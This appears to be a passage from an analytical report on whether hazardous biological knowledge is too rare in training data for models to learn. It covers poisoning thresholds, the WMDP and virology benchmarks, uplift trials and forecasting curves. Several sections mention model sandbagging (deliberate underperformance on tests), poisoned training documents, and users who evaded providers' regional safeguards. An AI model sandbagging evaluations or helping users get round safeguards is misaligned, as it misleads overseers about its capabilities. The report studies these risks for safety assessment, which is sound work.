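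Both results can hold because the larger model in the poisoning study had more parameters as well as more data. It was about 22 times the size of the smaller one, which would make the threshold share about 35 times lower under the power law for biographies. The data grew by a factor of about 20, so the count needed to reach the threshold would fall somewhat rather than rise. A threshold that is really a share can therefore look like a constant count if models and datasets grow together.

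The studies also differ in what the models had to learn. The malicious documents all taught one behaviour, which takes up little capacity. The biographies contained millions of unrelated facts, and learning one did not help the model learn another. By the knapsack argument, learning a single pattern that recurs in hundreds of documents is a much better use of capacity than learning from the same number of documents about different people. This comparison is speculative, since the power law comes from work on facts and nobody has shown that it applies to implanted behaviours.

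The evidence on linear representations also favours the count over the share. OLMo-7B needed about 1,000 co-occurrences to represent a relation linearly, whether it reached that count within the first 41 billion tokens or only after 2 trillion. The share was about 50 times lower in the second case, so if only the share mattered, those relations should not have formed linear representations. With only 24 relations, however, the threshold is approximate, and a moderate effect of the share could go unnoticed.

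The document count may be a useful guide across successive generations of models. If parameters and training data both grow tenfold, the measured power law implies that a model needs about 30 per cent fewer documents to learn a fact, a small change on a logarithmic scale. The same power law implies that the model needs ten times as many documents if only the data grows, and about a fourteenth as many if only the model grows.

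## How scarce hazardous knowledge is and how much of it models have

Forecasters can use the curves in the last two sections only if they know where hazardous knowledge falls on them. The rarity premise is that such knowledge appears so seldom in training data that models have not yet learned most of it. But knowledge can be scarce in four ways, and counting documents measures only one of them well.

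### Four senses of scarcity

To take a harmless example, the method for making a nearly forgotten regional cheese might survive in three scanned booklets. The argument from frequency assumes this kind of scarcity, in which few documents contain the knowledge. A researcher could count the booklets, and a filter could remove them without removing much else.

The method for another cheese might not appear in any single document, though all its parts are spread across ordinary ones. Dairy textbooks cover the bacteria, trade reports give the salt content and a travel guide describes the humid caves. To keep these parts from a model, a filter would have to delete a good deal of dairy science.

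Some knowledge is scarce because nobody has published it. A creamery may have detailed production records that it has never put online. Those records appear zero times in public data, however much the web grows. A model could learn from them only if its developer obtained them, for example by licensing the creamery's archive.

Other knowledge is tacit. Experienced cheesemakers can feel when the curd is ready to cut, and apprentices learn this by working alongside them. Text contains only traces of the skill, such as a forum reply about a failed batch.

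A dangerous capability may depend on all four kinds of knowledge, and whether the argument works depends on which one holds people back. If they lack a few explicit documents, counting and deleting those documents could both be useful. If they lack a large number of scattered facts, deleting those facts would also remove legitimate science. If they lack unpublished records or laboratory skill, there is little to delete, and a forecaster can learn almost nothing from the growth of web data.

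### Why there is no public count

Nobody outside the leading AI companies can count the hazardous documents in those companies' training sets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but gives no counts by subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only "diverse datasets" and a filtering process. A developer willing to publish a count would still have to decide which documents are hazardous, and publishing the list behind the count would direct people to them.

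A count of the public web is a poor substitute for a count of the training data because developers choose how often a model trains on each source. The Pile, the public dataset that Biderman and colleagues used for the Pythia models, includes its papers from the medical archive PubMed Central twice. Doubling adds little on a log-linear curve, but a developer could add more by having a language model write nine new versions of every paper, so that each fact appeared ten times as often. Near a threshold, the effect could be even larger, as it was with the Wikipedia biographies. Anthropic uses synthetic data, so it could have done something like this for Claude, but that doesn't establish that it did so in biology.

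Deduplication, which Anthropic also uses, makes rare material a larger share of the training data by removing extra copies of common material. A news story that hundreds of sites have copied may be reduced to one document, the same number as an obscure paper that appeared on only one site.

### The WMDP benchmark

Without counts, researchers test what models know. The standard proxy benchmark for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Academics and technical consultants wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). *ICCU* (2026) describes a smaller version, with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

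The question writers first set out how an attack in each field might proceed. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, much as someone could test for safe-breaking knowledge by asking how locks work. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more judged whether each biology or chemistry question was too sensitive to publish.

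Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release and used them to check the proxy. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, did about as well on these private questions as on the public ones. When the researchers applied unlearning, a technique for suppressing a model's knowledge of a subject, scores on both sets fell together. This is good evidence that the public questions track knowledge that is somewhat more hazardous, although the researchers tested only two models and the private questions had the same multiple-choice format.

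That format inflates scores. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of them right. It can do better if the correct option tends to be the longest or the most carefully worded, or if some of the wrong ones are implausible. With *k* for the share of answers that a model knows and *g* for its success rate when guessing at the rest,

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

The table shows how much the result depends on *g*. If a model can usually rule out two options without knowing the subject, *g* is about 50 per cent instead of 25.

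| Model and questions | Score | Known, if *g* is 25% | Known, if *g* is 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 65.5% | 54% | 31% |
| Yi-34B, biology | 76.3% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 400 WMDP questions | 84.8% | 80% | 70% |

The true value of *g* probably differs between models, since better models are also better at spotting an implausible option. Scores can also understate what a model knows if it underperforms without being told to. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent.

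Li and colleagues regard low scores as more informative than high ones. A model that does badly probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a model that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps.

WMDP also reveals little about rare documents, because much of what it covers isn't rare. Many of its biology questions come from published papers, and the WMDP paper describes parts of the material as easy to find through routine online sources. According to *ICCU*, the knowledge it tests substantially overlaps with pretraining data.

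### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues designed the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure knowledge that virologists learn in the lab and seldom write down, such as why an experiment failed and what to change. PhD-level virologists wrote the questions and reviewed one another's. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones.

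Guessing succeeds much less often under this rule, because six statements allow 64 possible selections and a random choice is right less than 2 per cent of the time. The rule also gives people low scores even when they judge most statements correctly. The mean score of 36 virology experts was 22.1 per cent. If every question had six statements and an expert's errors were independent, a score of 22 per cent would mean judging 78 per cent of the statements correctly. Under the same assumptions, a model that scored 58 per cent would be judging 91 per cent correctly. The model would still be clearly ahead, but by a smaller margin than in the headline scores.

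According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out a misuse attempt from start to finish. The report gives the Beam model's results on only the 107 of 279 questions that don't need images, whereas OpenAI uses a set of 322. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little.

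### Where models stood in late 2026

Models passed the expert baseline some time ago. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the median virologist. *Section 2* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's safety tests, reports scores of 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 58 per cent, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, which scored 59 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, scored 55.8 per cent. Progress on this test has nearly stopped, either because the remaining questions require something that more training doesn't provide or because experts would dispute some of the official answers.

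OpenAI gave Astra three other tests of laboratory knowledge. Because the company trains its models to refuse some biology questions, it also reports an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Score | Upper bound | Expert benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in well-known published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
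| Errors in protocols that are not online | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The benchmark is roughly an 80th-percentile expert's score, except on the tacit-knowledge test, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra refused about 27 per cent of the questions on that test. If it had answered those as accurately as the others, it would have scored about 86 per cent.

The second and fourth rows conflict with the frequency premise. Astra fell short of experts on well-known published protocols but beat them on procedures that scientists had written out from their own laboratory work. If the number of relevant documents decided the results, Astra should have done best, compared with experts, on the published protocols. The comparison is rough, because different experts took the two tests and the errors may differ in kind. But finding a mistake in an unfamiliar protocol, even an unpublished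 one, may depend mostly on general principles that ordinary textbooks explain, such as what happens when a sample is badly mixed.

A test without answer options gave similar results. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 per cent, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, on World-Class Bio, which asks for written answers about niche matters that only a handful of specialists know. On each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, Sol also outscored every human expert who took it.

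OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping novices make known weapons and helping experts develop new ones. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry, its level for meaningful help to novices, but says further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Anthropic likewise treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with a basic technical background. Both companies concluded that their models fall short of the higher level, which covers help to experts. Anthropic was less sure about the earlier Mythos 5, and wrote when it released that model that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers.

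According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 stays below the higher level because of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. These are mostly not gaps in factual knowledge. Some of the figures the model gave were guesses, and some were wrong by an order of magnitude. Biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the rating for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist.

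There is less evidence on chemistry. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a zero. OpenAI concentrates on biology because the potential harm is greater, and uses the biology results to set the level for both fields.

### Studies of people using models

Uplift studies test dangerous capabilities more directly than benchmarks do, but most cover only work on paper or on a screen. In the virology trial summarised in *Section 2*, mean scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants helped by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, while those helped by Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology benchmarks as novices without them, and often outscored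 experts.

Laboratory results are much weaker than benchmark results. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), 153 novices attempted tasks that model part of a virology workflow. Access to language models made participants an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference. Tacit skill may be the main obstacle, which would explain the gap between laboratory and benchmark results. Novices may also have asked poor questions or failed to notice wrong answers, and the trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind current ones.

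In a planning exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with people experienced in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model seems to have supplied most of the specialist knowledge that the generalists lacked, but there were only five teams, and none worked without the model for comparison.

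### Evidence from actual use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Three cases concerned viruses and two venoms and toxins. The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had disguised the purpose of their work.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The research is dual-use, and they may not know its final aim. The company points to the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, where most researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern seek out its models,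 not that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

These cases provide little evidence about whether Claude knows rare facts, because its users were already working scientists. In one, the safeguards limited a researcher to older, weaker models, which gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. In both cases, the models contributed speed and broad knowledge of the published literature, which depend more on common scientific text than on a few rare documents.

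### What high scores imply about rarity

A model may do well on a test of supposedly rare knowledge because that knowledge was more common in its training data than the test's designers thought. Or the knowledge may be rare, and the model may be large enough to learn it from a few documents. The model may also have worked out the answers from more general knowledge, in which case the assumption that the test requires recall is wrong.

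Expert baselines can't settle which of these is right, because they measure how many people know something, not how many documents state it. A virologist has time to read only a small part of the virology literature. A fact that only five specialists remember may appear in a hundred papers, and a model may have trained on all of them several times.

For WMDP, the most likely explanation is that the knowledge was never very rare. Zephyr-7B answered almost two-thirds of the biology questions correctly, whereas BLOOM-176B, with about 25 times as many parameters, answered only 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when they had about ten relevant documents. The answer options account for part of that difference, but probably not all of it. This explanation is weaker for the protocols that are not online. Astra can't have been trained on those, so it must have used similar protocols or general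 principles.

A better test would use a model with public training data. Researchers could count the passages that answer each virology question, as Gu, Jedidi and Lin did for ordinary questions, and check whether accuracy rises with the count. High accuracy on questions with no such passage would be evidence against the recall premise. A steep rise in accuracy with the count would support the frequency premise and show how rare the knowledge is.

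The existing scores are strong evidence against the broad version of the rarity premise, that specialised biology relevant to weapons is too scarce for models to have learned much of it. They provide little evidence about the narrower claim that explicit weapons material is rare, because the tests exclude such material. The closest thing to a test of that claim is the set of 122 private WMDP questions, and two fairly small models did about as well on those as on the rest.

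## Abilities that a count of documents does not capture

The recall premise is that a dangerous capability consists largely of recalling hazardous knowledge. If it is wrong, we can infer little from a low document count about what a model can do. A model might use small hints in many documents to infer a fact that no document states. It might combine common pieces of knowledge into something that hardly any document describes. Or it might reason to a result that nobody has written down.

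### Facts inferred from scattered hints

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that is missing from its training data. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is spread across the training documents and none of it is in the prompt.

In one experiment, researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between these places and known cities. One distance only puts a place somewhere on a circle, so no single statement identifies it, but several together do. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't identify a place from a close neighbour.

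No document identified City 50337 as Paris, so the co-occurrence count for that fact was zero. Yet when asked which city a name stood for, the models were right 56 per cent of the time. A model that had learned only the five possible answers would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The models also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57 per cent when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

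Other tasks required the models to combine much more evidence. In one, they trained on the results of single coin flips and had to tell whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to determine with 90 per cent confidence. Judging by the probabilities they assigned, 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4 identified the right coin. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and Llama 3 produced similar results on the one task it was given.

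The models seem to have inferred the hidden facts during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the same statements in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 did worse than it had after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on the cities task.

Reconstructing deleted science would be much harder for a model than these tasks. Each hidden city had 5,045 training statements, all using the same label, and the fine-tuning data contained only such hints. The experiment therefore replaced many statements of the fact with many hints, and the researchers did not look for the smallest number of hints that would work. In pretraining, the hints would be fewer, more varied and mixed with irrelevant text. The models were also unreliable with complicated patterns, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time, which are now more than two years old, were unlikely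 to manage the much harder inferences that would matter for safety.

Later experiments found related abilities, mostly concerning a model's own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could describe its code as insecure. In another of their experiments, a model trained to give 19th-century bird names behaved more broadly as if it were living then. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions models trained on risky choices that described themselves as risky, but only in some circumstances. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups such self-descriptions with the hidden cities, since both require a model to find a pattern across many examples. But a model that can describe its own behaviour may still be unable to infer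 a missing technical fact.

Sometimes a document count misses knowledge that is scattered through the training data in small pieces. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was trained on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, such as a quoted saying. Researchers could get basic French from the model with a suitable prompt. A count of French documents would have been misleadingly low because it would have left out these fragments, which a count of French words would have included.

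A direct test for such indirect learning is to delete the text that supports a fact and check whether the model can still answer. *Under the Influence* (2026) did this for facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training data. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on 601 facts in one corpus and by 3.2 points on 3,221 facts in Wikipedia. The drops were probably small because even the models trained on all the text scored poorly and had little accuracy to lose, though the models may instead have learned the facts from other text. The Wikipedia model trained on everything correctly answered 261 questions that the filtered model got wrong. Since a drop of 3.2 points is about 103 questions, the filtered model must have correctly answered about 158 that the full model got wrong, which suggests that chance had a large effect on the multiple-choice results.

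### Common pieces in a rare combination

Many useful answers require combining two facts that no document states together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models could recall each fact separately and answered well if they could write out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

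The model failed to answer immediately even though its training data included 450 worked examples of the same kind about other people. Making the model store the first fact in its earlier layers, where it would be available in time to look up the second, did not help either.

The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts could combine two facts without writing out their reasoning if both had appeared in the same training document, or if the models had learned one of them in pretraining. For example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Facts from pretraining are therefore easier to combine than invented ones, perhaps because Python appears in so many different contexts in the pretraining data. The study also found signs that the gap between immediate answers and answers with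 written reasoning is smaller in larger models. Current models can usually write out their reasoning, so the fact that two common facts appear in separate documents does little to stop a model from combining them.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture using existing mathematical tools that apparently had not been applied to that problem before. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". A search for documents applying those tools to the conjecture would presumably have found nothing, even though all the tools were in the literature.

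### Facts seen once, and discoveries

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the number of facts a model sees exactly once in its training documents predicts how well it can go beyond those documents.

Their argument starts from an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 50 species appear in the notebook only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. In general,

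chance of something new ≈ facts seen exactly once / total observations

Kalai and Vempala had used this estimate in 2024 to explain why language models make things up. If a model's probabilities match the data well, it should sometimes produce statements that it has never seen, and most unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries are also unseen statements. They suppose that some unseen statements form a frontier of plausible candidates. If a fraction γ of what the model proposes from this frontier is true, then

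discoveries / falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

A model with a γ of 0.5 makes one false proposal for every discovery, and a model with a γ of 0.1 makes nine. Having more facts seen only once allows more discoveries, but also more false proposals.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two open models to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties, its elements and a description of its crystal structure that left out the composition. The models trained on a November 2024 version of a materials database and were tested on formulas that first appeared in it between then and September 2025. A "fact" here was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose set of elements occurred only once, but kept the total number of examples the same. The table shows the percentage of new materials for which one model proposed the exact formula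 at least once in 16 attempts.

| Share of examples seen once | With the crystal structure | Without it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The other model showed the same trend, which also appeared when both models predicted how to edit a DNA sequence to change its activity in cells. In another test, on materials similar to those in the training data, false proposals increased along with discoveries, as the theory predicts.

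Training sets with more once-seen examples can also be more varied, which could explain the increase in discoveries. To control for this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and discoveries still increased with the share of examples seen once. The control is good but imperfect, because the sets still differed in how evenly they covered the combinations. With no once-seen examples, every combination appeared twice. When 40 per cent of examples were once-seen, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each.

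The result counts against the premise that frequency predicts capability. When more of the facts in a dataset of fixed size appear only once, the others are repeated less often, which should make recall worse, yet the models made more discoveries. A developer can't assume that an example is harmless just because a model is unlikely to remember it, since many such examples together may teach the model what a plausible new answer looks like.

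However, "once" refers to the fine-tuning set. The models may have trained on text about the same elements many times in pretraining, so the study doesn't measure the effect of seeing a fact once in a whole training corpus. The trend also disappeared when the researchers repeated the second stage of fine-tuning on the same data three or five times. The test only checked whether the model's formula matched the one in the database, and nobody made the proposed materials.

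### A proof with a frequency of zero

The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot, is about how hard it is to find even rough solutions to certain problems. It says that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99 per cent of a large set of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can do it in every case unless P equals NP. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so no training document contained a proof.

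In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives an account by Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Moshkovitz describes the model's main innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". Such a code represents information so that a few random checks reveal errors, and the Hadamard code is a textbook example. Yet the new construction first struck Moshkovitz as "some alien craziness". The model seems to have used common ideas to build something new, which is harder than applying a known tool in a new place.

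The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released together, after trying the model on about 4,000 problems. The model used an average of about three hours of computing for each problem it solved. Every solution appeared zero times in the training data, so nobody could have used that count to predict which 9 per cent of the problems the model would solve. The amount of related literature might have helped, but nobody has reported comparing it with the results.

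### From proofs to laboratories

A model working on mathematics can find out quickly and with little effort whether an idea works. In work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, a research version of Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Anthropic reports that the model then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The copies wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, and the model found a new lower bound.

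Laboratory work doesn't allow this kind of search, because rejecting a false proposal may take an experiment, while a proof checker can do it with almost no effort. If a team needed a week to test each idea, 650 failures would take twelve and a half years. A failed experiment is also harder to interpret than a failed proof, because the idea may be sound and the sample contaminated. In the table of new materials, a success meant that at least one of 16 proposals was right, but a chemist without the answer would have to make and test them to find out which.

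The skills that carry over are those a scientist uses at a desk, such as connecting results from different papers, planning an experiment and suggesting why one failed. These skills can reduce the number of experiments needed, and GPT-6 Astra's success at finding errors in unpublished protocols suggests that models already have some of them. Manual skill doesn't carry over, and rapid checking does so only for the parts of a project that software can simulate. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can produce an idea found in no document, but weak evidence that someone could make the idea work in a laboratory.

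### Rare components remain weak points

A rare capability may depend on how common its parts are. In CLIP, for example, the frequencies of individual objects predicted how well the model handled new combinations of them. Small language models can be worse at combining what they know.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97 per cent of questions about single facts, such as when someone was born or who their friend was, but only 1 or 2 per cent of questions that joined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

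The researchers then added training text that joined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on new questions that required joining facts about those people rose to as much as 76 per cent in one model, but stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone else. Questions that joined three facts remained equally hard whichever group they were about. The models had apparently learned more about particular people, not a general method for joining facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can join facts about something only if its pretraining text included that thing in contexts that combined such facts. That claim is too strong for current models in ordinary use, because the study tested small models that had to answer without writing out any steps.

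Written reasoning doesn't always remove the need for exposure, however. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic word problems that required up to 20 operations. Nearly all the problems shared one setting, such as animals in a zoo, while a few very easy ones used another, such as teachers in a school. The model then practised in both settings through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. If the rare setting had made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the skill did not transfer to it. If it had made up 1 per cent, the model could solve even the longest problems in that setting at least once in 128 attempts.

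One per cent was still about 100 million tokens out of ten billion. The model had trained only on these problems, so it could not learn the vocabulary of the rare setting from other text, as a model trained on the web could. Zhang and colleagues also found that reasoning can go beyond the training data when the components are familiar. After further training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, a model pretrained on problems of up to ten improved on problems of 15 to 20, which it had almost never solved before.

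A rare component can limit an entire task. If a model gets each of a task's five steps right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 59 per cent of the time. If it gets one step right only 20 per cent of the time, its success rate falls to 13 per cent, and even perfect performance on the other four would raise this only to 20 per cent.

Repeated attempts help if the model can check whether it got a difficult step right. Ten independent attempts at a step with a 20 per cent success rate give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. But a model that hasn't learned a fact may give the same wrong answer ten times and be unable to detect the error. Rare facts are therefore more serious obstacles than difficult calculations that the model can check.

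### Recall or reasoning?

One can judge whether a document count is relevant to a capability by breaking the capability into steps and separating those that need recall from those that need reasoning. Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if no one could work it out from rules (e.g. the year a novel came out) and systematic if it follows from rules (e.g. which of two decimals is larger).

Take the repair of an old clock that has lost one of its wheels.

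| Step | What it requires | What would predict success |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the maker from a stamp | Recall of an arbitrary fact | Number of documents that connect the stamp with the maker |
| Calculate how many teeth the lost wheel had | Reasoning from the other wheels and the pendulum | Scores on new problems of the same kind |
| Find out why the repaired clock keeps stopping | Recall of common faults, and reasoning about this one | Scores on unfamiliar faults |
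| Cut and fit the new wheel | Manual skill | Trials in a workshop |

A researcher can check whether a step is correctly labeled as recall or reasoning by giving the model the fact it may be missing. If the model then completes the step, it lacked the fact. If it still fails, it probably lacked the reasoning. The label may differ between models because a stronger model may work out what a weaker one has to remember. A user can also supply a missing fact in the prompt, so a step that requires only recall may not stop someone who has the right document.

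It also matters whether the task needs the step. Deleting every page about the stamp might prevent a model from naming the clockmaker, but the owner could get the clock running without knowing who made it.

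## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from frequency

Document counts are mainly relevant to the steps of a task that require recall. To predict when a model will be able to do such a step, a forecaster needs a count of the relevant documents, a curve that relates counts to scores, the size of the future model, and the score at which the model's help begins to matter.

The pass mark is the hardest of these to choose, because quiz scores alone can't determine the right standard for a dangerous capability. Suppose a task depends on 20 facts. A model that recalls each fact 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will recall all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. But if the user can look up whatever is missing, a model that recalls half of them may be a great help.

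### A worked forecast

The study of scholarly references by Smith and colleagues gives a curve for a harmless task, with quality scored from 0 to 1. In straight-line fits, quality rose by about 0.224 for each tenfold increase in parameters among the Llama models, and by about 0.080 for each tenfold increase in the number of papers on a topic across all the model families. The ratio is 2.8, so a tenfold increase in parameters offsets about 2.8 tenfold decreases in the number of papers. A model ten times as large should therefore do as well on a topic with 160 papers as the smaller model does on one with 100,000.

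Suppose a model scores 0.5 on a topic with 100,000 papers. On a topic with 1,000 papers, two tenfold steps rarer, the lines predict a score of 0.34. Raising that score to 0.5 would take a model with about five times as many parameters (10^0.71).

The slopes apply only to mid-range scores, because a straight line would eventually predict a quality below 0 or above 1. On the S-curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to the same data, quality rises at a rate of 0.37 per tenfold increase in parameters where quality is 0.5, but only 0.13 where it is 0.1 or 0.9. The straight lines are less steep than the middle of the curve because they also average over its flat ends. The curve's offset is also slightly different, at 3.2 tenfold steps. In the formula, this offset is the same at every level of quality, but it is of little practical use near either end, where both effects are very small.

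The offset also depends on the task and on how researchers score it. When Smith and colleagues rescored the answers only on whether each title belonged to a real paper, the coefficients for size and frequency became 2.08 and 0.52. With these coefficients, a tenfold larger model offsets a 10,000-fold drop in frequency, compared with about 1,650-fold under the original scoring. They warn against treating any of these coefficients as universal constants.

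Solving their original formula for model size gives the number of parameters *P*, in billions, that a model needs to reach quality *q* on a topic with *S* papers:

log₁₀ *P* = (ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) + 5.19 − 0.46 log₁₀ *S*) / 1.48

| Papers on the topic | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.8 | Quality 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 90 billion | 780 billion | 2.7 trillion |
| 1,000 | 375 billion | 3.2 trillion | 11 trillion |
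| 10 | 1.6 trillion | 14 trillion | 48 trillion |

The largest model in the fit had 405 billion parameters, so most of these figures are extrapolations. In them, the required model size depends far more on the pass mark than on the count. Raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the required size by 30, while a hundredfold error in the count changes it only about fourfold. A forecaster can therefore work with a poor count, but would gain little from a good one.

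### The quadrillion-parameter extrapolation

Kandpal and colleagues made an earlier, far more pessimistic forecast of this kind using models from 2022. They took questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. They then extended the line to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people or a strong system trained for the task. In their introduction, they give a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters as an example of the size needed, but in their results section they put it at more than a quintillion (10¹⁸).

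The line had an R² of 0.98, so it accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in accuracy between the models. The fit is excellent, but it covers only models from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, a range of 2.5 tenfold steps. Reaching a quadrillion parameters takes another 3.75 steps, and a quintillion takes 6.75. R² measures only how close these points lie to the line, so it cannot show whether the line continues beyond them.

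There was good reason to expect accuracy on rare facts to bend upwards, because it starts near the bottom of an S-curve, where a short stretch can look straight and gentle. In Li's tests, for example, the slope was far steeper for moderately obscure facts than for the most obscure. Extending a straight line from the bottom of the curve will therefore overestimate the model size needed to learn those facts.

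### What later models recall

Later models provide a rough check. The fairest comparison is with closed-book tests, in which a model answers without searching, because the BLOOM models could not search either.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions selected from a larger OpenAI set. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5 per cent correctly and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 72.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent in Li's second most obscure tier, which contains facts that a trillion-parameter reference model got wrong. In the most obscure tier, the leading models scored only 22 to 28 per cent, and Li thinks some of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

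OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.5's size. Li estimates it from the model's overall score at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Because this estimate is based on the model's knowledge, it can't serve as independent evidence in a forecast of knowledge. But it is good enough to show that high scores on obscure facts did not require anything like a quadrillion parameters, since even the top of the range is less than a sixtieth of that.

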